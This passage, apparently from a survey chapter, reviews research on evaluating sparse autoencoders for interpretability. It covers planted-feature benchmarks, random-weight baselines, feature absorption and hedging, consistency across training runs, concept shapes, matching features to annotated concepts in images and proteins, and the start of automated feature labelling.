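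That explanation doesn't work for the data in which all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of those features. The other three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200. A dictionary with thousands of directions in only 100 dimensions can approximate a given point with many different combinations of a few directions, and these three SAEs had learned the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on how many directions each input can use allows fewer of these alternatives.

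*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with about 16,000 features, some of which tend to occur together or form hierarchies. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it, and TopK again did best. Its average cosine similarity to the true features was 0.64 or 0.83, depending on how many features could be active. The other three ranged from 0.31 to 0.50, yet still explained 77–89% of the variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that a more elaborate design, Matching Pursuit, reconstructs the data better by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the true ones.

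### SAEs with random parts

The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues instead stopped part of the SAE from learning and checked how much its scores fell. In one baseline, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the cut-offs and the decoder.

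The researchers compared these with fully trained SAEs on three standard tests besides variance explained. In the labelling test, one language model wrote a label from a feature's strongest examples, and another used the label to predict which of 100 texts activate the feature. The detection test measured how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing scores 0.50. In the editing test, the researchers replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", aiming to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French. The score is the average of the edit's success at changing the intended fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

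The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labelling scores were close too, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with a decoder close to random.

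Some of these results are less surprising than they look. Labels and detection depend on which inputs activate a feature. The encoder determines this, and it was free to learn in two of the three baselines, so a random decoder needn't harm labels or detection much. Keeping a decoder direction close to its random starting point also leaves it a lot of freedom to change. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction that training favours, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which cuts that 0.6 to about 0.31, detection fell only slightly, to 0.64, and editing to 0.68.

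The random encoder is a better test of labels, because its features respond to directions that were set at random and never trained. About 30% of these features still got labelling scores above 0.7. Perhaps the texts furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common that a language model can usually name.

The editing test has a different weakness. An edit that does nothing scores about half marks, because it leaves every other fact unchanged. In Llama 3 8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than chance, yet it scored 0.49 on editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained SAE. The random decoder's 0.55 in the table is therefore only slightly better than doing nothing, though the 0.73 above it is a real success.

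Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say their baselines "match" trained SAEs. Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. But the margins were often small, so a good score on one of these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own categories. They present the result as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds a control at the other extreme, an artificial "oracle" whose features are exactly the true ones. A useful test should rank the oracle first and the random SAEs last.

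### Absorption and hedging

A feature that seems to mean "starts with L" might not activate on "lion" because a separate feature for lions activates instead. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found gaps like this in SAEs trained on real models and worked out why training produces them. They had models name the first letter of a word, and trained probes on the activations to check whether they contained information about the letter.

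In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature detects words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It misses "short", even though the probe gets "short" right and the model can spell it. Another feature, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", fires instead and has absorbed the information about the first letter. This second feature's direction points only slightly towards "starts with S", but it fires about five times as strongly as the main feature normally would, so it contributes about as much of the S direction. Switching it off affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other feature, but had no significant effect when the S part of its direction was removed first.

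The sparsity penalty encourages this. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for whatever else is distinctive about "short", with both of length one and at right angles. Suppose the activation is $f_1+f_2$ for "short" and $f_1$ for other S words. An SAE with one feature for each direction would activate both features on "short" with a strength of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2.

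Now subtract $f_2$ from the first feature's encoder weights. Its value on "short" becomes

$$(f_1-f_2)\cdot(f_1+f_2)=1-1=0$$

while its value on other S words is still 1. Then change the second feature's decoder direction to $f_1+f_2$, so that it can rebuild "short" alone. The SAE still reconstructs every word perfectly, but the penalty on "short" has fallen from 2 to 1. This version of the argument makes the second direction longer than one. If its length has to stay at one, as in most SAEs, the feature must fire with a strength of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, which is still less than 2. Partial absorption already lowers the penalty, so training can get there in small steps. Designs that keep only the $k$ strongest features have no such penalty, but absorption frees up one of the $k$ places.

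Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four planted features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them all perfectly. When one could occur only together with another, absorption affected that pair, but the SAE still recovered the other two. On real models, they found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the main feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly replaces it. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same first-letter test to evaluate a newer design.

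Splitting causes less trouble than absorption. In another of the Gemma SAEs, one feature responds to words with a capital L and another to words with a small l, and anyone who finds both can combine them. With absorption, neither the label "starts with S" nor the texts that activate the feature reveal that "short" is an exception. Absorption may also explain why the Arabic feature doesn't respond to the prefix "al-".

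A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes another problem, called hedging. In *Feature Hedging* (2025), Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE that had room for one feature on data that contained two. The second feature occurred only when the first did, in a fifth of those cases. The SAE learned a blend of the two directions, with about a quarter as much of the second as of the first, because the blend gives a lower squared error than the first direction alone. In SAEs trained on real models, hedging was worst in small dictionaries but was still present at 65,536 features, the largest size tested. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by making the first part of the dictionary reconstruct activations without the rest. That part is in effect a small dictionary, so hedging is worse in these SAEs.

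### Whether different SAEs find the same features

If SAEs were recovering a fixed list of features, a larger SAE would add missing features and leave the others unchanged. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of the small language model GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Some features added something new, such as a feature for the phrase "make sure" that appears in the SAE with 1,536 features but has no counterpart in the one with 768. Others duplicated what was already there and worked only as replacements for the smaller SAE's features. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once, as if the larger SAE had combined them. As in the giraffe thought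 experiment, sparsity favours such combinations once the SAE has enough features to include them, because a single feature for blue squares can replace one for blue and one for squares.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts labelled as scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. A language model that saw only the labels of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the four wrong answers were random features, so the parts only had to be roughly on topic. The parts also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so those listed for Einstein may well leave out some of what the feature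 represents. Still, the experiment is evidence against treating features from a large dictionary as the smallest units of a model's representations.

Even sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. For SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none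 of the other eight.

The unshared features had lower labelling scores on average, but many of them made sense. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases (labelling score 0.87), but the closest feature in the other run was unrelated. Anyone looking for that category in the second SAE would wrongly conclude that the model didn't have it. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries.

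Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, reporting a consistency of 0.80 between runs of TopK SAEs on a language model's activations. This contradicts Paulo and Belrose's result less than it seems to, because 0.80 is the average cosine similarity over all pairs. If half the pairs were identical and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would pass Paulo and Belrose's cut-off.

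Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem under which any two dictionaries that fit the data must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features. The theorem requires that every input use at most $k$ features, that no two combinations of $k$ features produce the same activation, and that the reconstruction be perfect, which SAEs never achieve on a real model's activations. The data must also include a suitable set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples, where $d$ is the number of features. That is 940,800 examples for 16 features with three active at once, and far more than anyone could collect for a real dictionary. Fewer may be enough in practice. With 50,000 examples of 16 features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, compared with 0.63 for the standard design.

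SAEs can also agree with each other without being accurate. Paulo and Belrose found that standard SAEs on GPT-2 agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, although TopK recovers planted features better. Several runs can easily make the same mistake if the data causes it, as with hedging.

### Features that vanish when a phrase gets longer

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found that many of the features active on a noun become inactive when adjectives are added, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. They put each of 200 nouns into the sentence "This is a ...", then added up to five adjectives, and looked only at the features active on the noun itself. Typically 20% to 60% of the features active on the bare noun were inactive in the longer phrases, and more became inactive with each added adjective. In a similar test on artificial data with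 planted features, large enough SAEs had nearly the same features active on two things together as on each of them separately.

Absorption, where a feature for yellow shovels takes over from one for shovels, doesn't seem to explain the loss. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption, but they lost features in much the same way. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that accidental overlap between directions could account for so much of the loss. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used the information. Most of these had values close to zero on the noun, which suggests they had faded rather than been actively suppressed.

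Some of the loss may be harmless, because the activation on a noun also carries information about the word before it and the words likely to follow, and an adjective can change both. But the loss means that a list of active features can't be read as a list of the properties the model assigns to an object. If the feature for "tools" doesn't activate on "yellow shovel", the model may still represent the shovel as a tool.

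### The shapes that an SAE can capture

So far the true features have all been single directions, which may be the wrong shape for some concepts. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that each SAE design has a built-in assumption about shape. In the standard design, called ReLU, and in JumpReLU, a feature is active when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds a cut-off. The activations that exceed it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If a concept's activations form a cluster surrounded by other clusters, any half-space that contains the concept also contains some of its neighbours. In a two-dimensional test, ReLU and JumpReLU features had low F1 scores for a cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest.

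In TopK, a feature is active when its value is among the $k$ highest, so the active features are those that point most nearly in the activation's direction. Each feature therefore covers a wedge of angles, which works badly when two concepts lie in the same direction at different distances from the centre. TopK also uses the same number of features for every input, although a concept such as true or false may need only one dimension and a role-playing story may need many.

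Days of the week are a curved concept in some models, which arrange them in a circle with Sunday next to Monday. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one. A feature that points at Monday has a value of 1 there and $\cos(360^\circ/7)\approx0.62$ on Sunday and Tuesday, so a half-space with its cut-off between those values picks out Monday alone. Seven features like this would match seven human concepts perfectly, but none of them would contain the fact that Tuesday comes after Monday, which depends on how their directions are arranged.

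An SAE could also describe the circle with four broad features spaced at right angles. With a cut-off of zero, the feature that points at Monday would be active on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. It would look like an odd cross-cutting category by itself, but the four features together would reproduce every point on the circle exactly. The sparsity penalty for any day is 1 with the seven narrow features and up to about 1.41 with the four broad ones, so training favours the narrow features if the SAE has enough features to include them.

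Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, develop a general theory of the two ways an SAE can capture a curved concept. It can do so globally, with a small group of features that together span the concept, or locally, with features that each cover one patch. Either way, a group of features represents the concept, so someone who labels features one at a time could easily miss it. There is some evidence of this in real models. Engels and colleagues (2024), cited by Leask and colleagues, found that a cluster of SAE features in GPT-2 traces a cycle on the names of weekdays.

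Hindupur and colleagues propose SpaDE, a design whose features respond to how close an activation is to a learned example point. It can fit a feature around a cluster and use more features for some inputs than for others. It did better on their artificial data, on a small model trained on formal languages and on an image model. But they doubt that any one design is best for all data, so researchers need some idea of a concept's shape before they look for it.

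### What these tests leave open about large models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. If an SAE fails when the features are single directions by construction, it is very unlikely to succeed on a real model. Passing is much weaker evidence that it will succeed, because a real model may have curved concepts, or no definite list of features at all if the strong feature hypothesis is false. For example, TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of the equally common planted features, but on Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with random parts remained competitive with trained ones.

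Failure on artificial data is also inconclusive if the data are harder than real activations. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. With 20 active features of strength 1, the other 19 disturb the reading of any one feature by about $0.1\times\sqrt{19}\approx0.44$. The same estimate for 160 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is 0.26. By this measure, the test in which three designs recovered 7–9% of the features was considerably more crowded than the real model. But it was easier in other ways, because its features were independent and the SAEs had the right settings.

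The first-letter task avoids these doubts by using real models, but few concepts are as simple as spelling. A program can list every word that starts with S. There is no such list for deception, and people disagree about borderline cases. If some kinds of deception had their own features, the sparsity penalty could leave similar gaps in a general "deception" feature, and researchers would have no automatic way to find them.

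## Matching features to concepts that people have annotated

People have labelled large collections of photographs, sentences and proteins by hand, mostly for other purposes. Researchers can run a real model on such a collection, record which features are active on each item, and compare them with the labels. This is less certain than a test with planted features, because the labels contain mistakes and nobody knows whether the model uses the same concepts, but the concepts can be much richer than the first letter of a word.

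### Scoring neurons against a list of visual concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did this for single neurons in image classifiers, years before researchers trained SAEs on language models. They merged several image collections into one with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each neuron they set a cut-off that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions. They then compared the region above the cut-off, $M$, with the region that people had labelled with a concept, $L$:

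$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}$$

This "intersection over union" (IoU) is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04, which corresponds to an F1 of about 0.08. This threshold is low, but the strict cut-off used to define a neuron's region limits the scores of even very precise neurons. If cats filled 5% of the image area, a neuron whose whole region lay on cats would have a precision of 1 and an IoU of only 0.10.

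Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons match human concepts better than mixtures of neurons do. They applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 neurons, which replaced the neurons with 256 mixtures of them. The rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it afterwards classifies every image exactly as before. Yet the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So being good at the task did not guarantee the match with human concepts, and most directions in the layer did not match a concept on the list.

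Human raters then judged whether the automatic labels fitted the image patches that activate each neuron most. In the last of the five layers tested, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the human ones, because the list had too few words for the simple patterns that early neurons respond to. A matching procedure always returns the best match on its list, even if the right concept is missing. One neuron in a later layer got the label "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

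### Matching groups of features

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to SAEs in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained four designs of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on the activations of two image models. CLIP had learned from images with captions, and DINOv2 from images alone. The human labels came from CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object.

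They treated a feature as active on an image if its value was above zero, however small. The simplest way to match is to give each concept the single feature with the highest F1. But splitting can spread a concept over several features, so they also built groups of up to three with a greedy search:

1. Choose the feature that best matches the images that show the concept.
2. Remove the images on which that feature is active from the target.
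3. Choose the feature that best matches the images still left in the target, and keep it only if the F1 of the whole group goes up.

A group is active whenever any of its members is. For choosing the features, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision generally worked best:

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{0.25\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The 1,000 animal photographs show why this helps. By F1, "animals in the air" was a better match for "bird" than "water birds". By $F_{0.5}$, land birds score 0.86, water birds 0.77 and animals in the air 0.63. The search takes the land birds first, which leaves 90 birds in the target. It then takes the water birds, which cover 80 of those, and the group's F1 reaches 0.97. Adding the animals in the air would bring in 100 animals that aren't birds, such as bats and butterflies, so the search stops.

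A search through thousands of features will also find some matches by luck. Klotz and colleagues therefore ran the same search on an SAE with random, untrained weights and subtracted its score. This correction matters a lot when comparing dictionaries of different sizes, because the untrained score rose steadily as the dictionary grew. They also checked other popular measures against random baselines. One of them, which rates how similar a feature's images are to each other, hardly changed when random numbers replaced the trained SAE's activations. Another was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

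Groups of features scored higher than single features in every design and on both sets of images. How the features were chosen also mattered. For one Matryoshka SAE with 256 features, taking the ten features with the best individual scores gave a corrected score of 0.08 on COCO, while the greedy search gave 0.34. Most concepts didn't need large groups. With a limit of 20 features instead of three, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer.

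However, every SAE scored well below a probe trained with the human labels on the same activations. The activations contained information about the labeled concepts, but the SAEs had recovered only part of it as features that fit the labels.

Some of the shortfall is due to the labels. Klotz and colleagues found that three of the four images that most strongly activated the group for "orange upperparts" showed birds that were orange underneath, so the features had picked up the colour but not its location. In the images for "striped breast", one bird had clear stripes but the wrong label. The group for "purple underparts" was a real failure, with no correct images among its top four, probably because so few birds in the collection have that colour.

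### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match a concept because it responds to something that usually appears with that concept. One feature that matched "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. We could test whether the feature depends on the ball or on the tennis by removing only the ball from the images.

Klotz and colleagues did this with an image generator. They changed one attribute of a bird, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, or removed one kind of object from a scene. After checking the results they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their score for an SAE is

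$$\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the group matched to the attribute that they added. The change is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same average for the attribute that they removed. A perfect SAE would score 2 on the birds, and 1 on the scenes, where they only removed things. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on both.

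This test exposed a problem with large dictionaries. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP, the matching score on bird images kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the attribute-change score peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. On the scenes, matching scores rose with dictionary size and then levelled off. The attribute-change score eventually fell for three of the four designs, though for JumpReLU only at 4,096 features. For the fourth, Matryoshka, it improved up to 2,048 features, but scores were lower overall. The declines were milder with DINOv2. Across all the SAEs trained on CLIP, the two scores rose together for birds, but for scenes they were almost uncorrelated for groups and negatively correlated for single features.

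Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. Their specific numbers probably won't carry over to language models, whose SAEs are far larger and trained on far more varied data. More generally, a good match on existing images doesn't prove that a feature responds to the concept itself.

The edits should also leave the groups for other attributes unchanged, but those groups switched on or off about 12% of the time for scenes and 21% for birds. Klotz and colleagues call this low, but 21% seems high for images that are supposed to differ in only one respect. Faulty edits may explain some of it, since reviewers in a blind recheck rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

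Even a perfect score would support only a claim about which inputs activate the feature, not the claim that the model relies on the feature to identify a bird.

### Comparing an SAE with a dictionary built from labels

People annotate the concepts that interest them, but the model may compute with different ones. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tried to avoid this problem by choosing a task that earlier researchers had already analyzed. GPT-2 reads a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" and has to continue with "Mary". The earlier researchers had found that the model relies on three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

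Makelov and colleagues used these attributes to build a dictionary from labels. Its entry for sentences whose answer is "Mary" is a difference between two averages:

$$u_{\text{Mary}}=\mathbb{E}[x\mid\text{the answer is Mary}]-\mathbb{E}[x]$$

They could then approximate any activation $x$ as the overall average plus three entries, one for each attribute. To change the answer from Mary to Alice, they subtracted $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and added $u_{\text{Alice}}$. They counted an edit as accurate if the model's next word matched the one it produced when they copied in the activation from a real sentence about Alice.

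For each SAE, the researchers allowed an edit of the same size, removing one feature and adding another. Standard SAEs did much worse than the labelled dictionary. TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, both newer designs, came close to it, especially when the researchers chose features by how well the edits worked rather than by how well the features matched the three attributes. So an SAE can be useful for controlling a model even if its features don't closely match the human concepts.

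But these SAEs were trained on sentences from the task itself. Standard SAEs trained on general text did even worse. In a separate task with a small model trained on children's stories, TopK SAEs trained on the same stories could not reproduce the full effect of the labelled dictionary, even with eight features changed. The good result may therefore depend on knowing the task in advance, which would seriously limit the method's use for discovering unexpected concepts.

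In one mismatch, SAEs split the order of the names, which has only two possible values, into ten or more features. Each feature was active on a small set of sentences with no obvious shared meaning. The splitting happened again with different random starts and training sentences, so it wasn't an accident of one run. In an artificial version with two clusters of points, an SAE with many features could reach a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one feature per cluster.

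The other mismatch occurred at a place where GPT-2 represents both names. At the best settings, SAEs had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of the names that appear once, but for only 10% of the names that appear twice. Both kinds of name affected the model's output about equally there. The difference seems to arise because the names that appear once have slightly longer directions. When Makelov and colleagues shrank those directions, the SAEs found more of the names that appear twice. They call this *occlusion*, and it is another reason a missing feature doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

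### Whether features form hierarchies

Human concepts also stand in relations to each other. A robin is a bird, and a bird is an animal. Matching features to concepts one at a time can't tell us whether an SAE has captured this. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out what a hierarchy of features should look like, and how to measure each part:

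| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each feature has a clear meaning | Similarity of the images that activate it |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Whether the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Children of one parent resemble each other | Similarity of their strongest images |
| An active child implies an active parent | How often the parent is active when the child is |
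| The parent is usually at least as strong | How often its activation equals or exceeds the child's |
| A parent often comes with a child | How often any child is active when the parent is |
| Parent and child get stronger together | Correlation between their strengths |

The researchers trained six types of SAE, each with about 6,100 features, on the activations of CLIP, DINOv2 and the multimodal language model Gemma 4. One type, H-SAE, has a built-in hierarchy. For the others, they made feature A the parent of feature B if A was active at least 90% of the time that B was, giving stronger activations more weight. They then removed isolated fragments and features with huge numbers of children.

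Some of the measures were checked on ImageNet, an image collection with a hierarchy made by people. Child categories scored as more specific than their parents 94% of the time, so the measure of specificity seems reasonable.

The table shows the CLIP results, averaged over three training runs. One Matryoshka design nests dictionaries of increasing size, and the other nests increasing numbers of active features.

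| Design | Features in the hierarchy | Parents | Features at the third level or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE (features in weighted groups) | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested activity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

The sixth design, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed CLIP's activations best of all but produced no hierarchy, because it rarely activates similar features together.

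Even the plain TopK SAE arranged about a third of its features into a sensible hierarchy, with children that were more specific than their parents and resembled one another. The activations fit the hierarchy much less well. The TopK SAE's child features rarely activated alongside their parents, and in every SAE design, many parents activated more weakly as their children activated more strongly. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, because the parent weakens instead of turning off. Matryoshka SAEs reduce ordinary absorption but still show soft absorption.

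Building in a hierarchy did not help. H-SAE's parent and child features were active together, as its design requires, but the children were almost never more specific than their parents. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

The Matryoshka SAE with nested activity looks far better in the table, and parts of its hierarchy are quite convincing. It has a feature for birds, with chickens below it, and roosters, hens and eggs below those. Angels are also under birds, probably because of the wings. But around 1,700 of its 3,341 features overlap heavily with a sibling, meaning that both are active on more than half of the images that activate either. Some of the extra depth may therefore come from repeating the same concept.

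Other groups make sense only given that CLIP learned from captioned images. A feature for "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, which share little except an English word in their captions. Some groups make no sense. One parent feature, automatically labeled "asheville", responds mainly to birds in the sky, and its children include the moon and plants.

These tests judge similarity by an image model's activations, not by asking people. A group like "pool" could pass if its images produce similar activations in CLIP. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend human inspection as well.

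### Hierarchies in a model's mistakes

In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024) look for human hierarchies in a model's outputs, so they don't need an SAE. A classifier that splits its probability between oak and maple may still have a good concept of a tree. To test this, they add up the model's probabilities for all the classes under each human concept, then compare the uncertainty before and after, measured by the entropy $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$.

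Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, for an entropy of 1.37 bits. If all three classes are trees, the probability of "tree" is 100% and the entropy one level up is zero, so the human concept accounts for all of the model's uncertainty. If they belong to three unrelated concepts, the entropy one level up is still 1.37 bits.

Boggust and colleagues applied this to an image classifier trained on 100 classes, which the dataset's creators had sorted into 20 broader groups. The concept "people" accounted for 74% of the model's uncertainty about images of babies, boys, girls, men and women. Most of its mistakes were less sensible. The model concentrated its probabilities on a single class or a single broader group in nearly half of all its decisions, but these decisions accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. In about half of its mistakes, it spread its probabilities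 over at least four groups.

Some of the mismatches come more from the human hierarchy than from the model. On one image, the model was uncertain between a shark, a whale and a dolphin. The hierarchy puts sharks with fish and the other two with aquatic mammals, so this counts as confusion between groups. But the images are only 32 pixels wide, and at that size the three animals look much the same. "Large ocean animals" is also a reasonable human concept, though the dataset's makers didn't choose it. The dataset also has two groups of vehicles with no real difference between them, because every group had to contain exactly five classes.

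The same thing happened when Boggust and colleagues asked four experts to compare the diagnosis codes in a hospital dataset with the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The experts found places where hospitals used the codes differently from the official classification. They also found known faults in the classification itself, some of which the WHO has since addressed.

### When the database is incomplete

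Protein research offers the clearest examples of discovered categories correcting human records. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict amino acids as a language model predicts words. Biologists record what parts of a protein do in databases such as Swiss-Prot. *InterPLM* (2024) trained SAEs on a protein language model and found 2,548 features per layer that matched Swiss-Prot concepts, compared with 46 neurons. An SAE has more chances to match by luck because it has many more features than the layer has neurons, but that seems unlikely to explain a more than fiftyfold difference.

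Some features were active on proteins for which Swiss-Prot didn't list the matching concept. A matching score counts each of these cases as an error, but *InterPLM* reports that the feature was often right and Swiss-Prot was missing the annotation.

Biologists have recorded little of what there is to know about proteins. To identify a motif, a short sequence pattern with a particular function, they have to find regions that share the function and then align them. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the main database of such motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025. Models trained on those entries are biased towards what biologists already know, which is a good reason to try unsupervised methods.

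But gaps in the database can also be used to explain away a bad feature's errors. A blind comparison could distinguish real gaps from errors. Suppose a feature is active on 100 proteins, and the database lists a certain binding site for 80 of them. Biologists could examine the other 20, mixed with 20 similar proteins that have no listed site and do not activate the feature, without knowing which are which. If they find the site in 15 of the proteins that activate the feature and only one of those that don't, the database has gaps and the feature's true precision is 0.95. If they find it in one protein in each group, the feature is probably wrong. If they find it in 15 in each group, the database has gaps but the feature doesn't help locate them.

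A feature that matches no entry is harder to assess because there are no known cases to start from. *InterPLM* used a language model to write descriptions of features, and these predicted which proteins would activate a feature strongly, even for features with no matching Swiss-Prot annotation. That suggests a regular pattern, but it's weak evidence of a real biological category, since even features with random encoder directions can get good labelling scores. Retraining the SAE from a different random start and checking whether the feature reappears would help, although a real category can fail that test too.

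The best evidence would be a measurement that doesn't depend on the model or the database. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* came closer to this by looking for features that tend to be active in nanobodies (small antibody fragments) with high melting temperatures. Some of these features picked out parts of the molecule already known to stabilise it, such as disulfide bonds, and others picked out parts that nobody had characterised. A laboratory could alter those uncharacterised parts and see whether the melting temperature falls. Experts still had to do a lot of manual analysis to work out what the features meant.

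### What any fixed list leaves out

A short list of concepts leaves most features in a large dictionary unmatched. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE features from Gemma 2 2B with a human-made list of 1,448 concepts, such as "panda" and "breadsticks". Each layer had about 65,000 features, so even if every concept had three features of its own, less than 7% of a layer's features would be matched. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of the unmatched features in their own SAEs represent backgrounds and other low-level patterns that annotators had no reason to label.

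A longer list of annotated concepts would help, but only with concepts that someone has thought of and can apply to individual cases. Nobody would have listed "base64 strings that encode ordinary text" before Bricken and colleagues found the feature for it. Binary labels also miss anything that comes in degrees, and people can't easily annotate an intermediate step in a calculation, such as the value of a counter.

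Annotating thousands of examples for each new concept is also expensive. Yan and colleagues avoided this cost by comparing the words on their list with labels that a language model had already written for the features. This method is quick, but it doesn't check which examples activate each feature. For example, their search for "fox" returned features about Fox News.

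## Labels written and scored by language models

A language model wrote the labels that Yan and colleagues searched, as is now usual. An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to examine one by one. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) put the cost of labelling a million features with a language model at about $200. A language model usually checks the labels too, so we need to know how far to trust a good score.

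### From word lists to labelling pipelines

Researchers working on topic models had a similar problem years earlier. In 2009 Jonathan Chang and colleagues showed people the five most probable words of a topic together with an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but common in another. If the topic's words are "court", "judge", "appeal", "sentence" and "jury", almost anyone can pick out "goalkeeper" as the intruder. If people can't find the intruder, the topic probably has no theme that they recognise. Chang and colleagues found that the models that best predicted new documents did not always have the topics that made the most sense to people. Their test shows whether a topic is coherent, but not whether a particular name fits it.

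In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write and test labels for single neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. Later labelling pipelines have much the same parts. The one that Paulo and colleagues built for SAE features works as follows:

1. Run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of text, and record where each feature is active.
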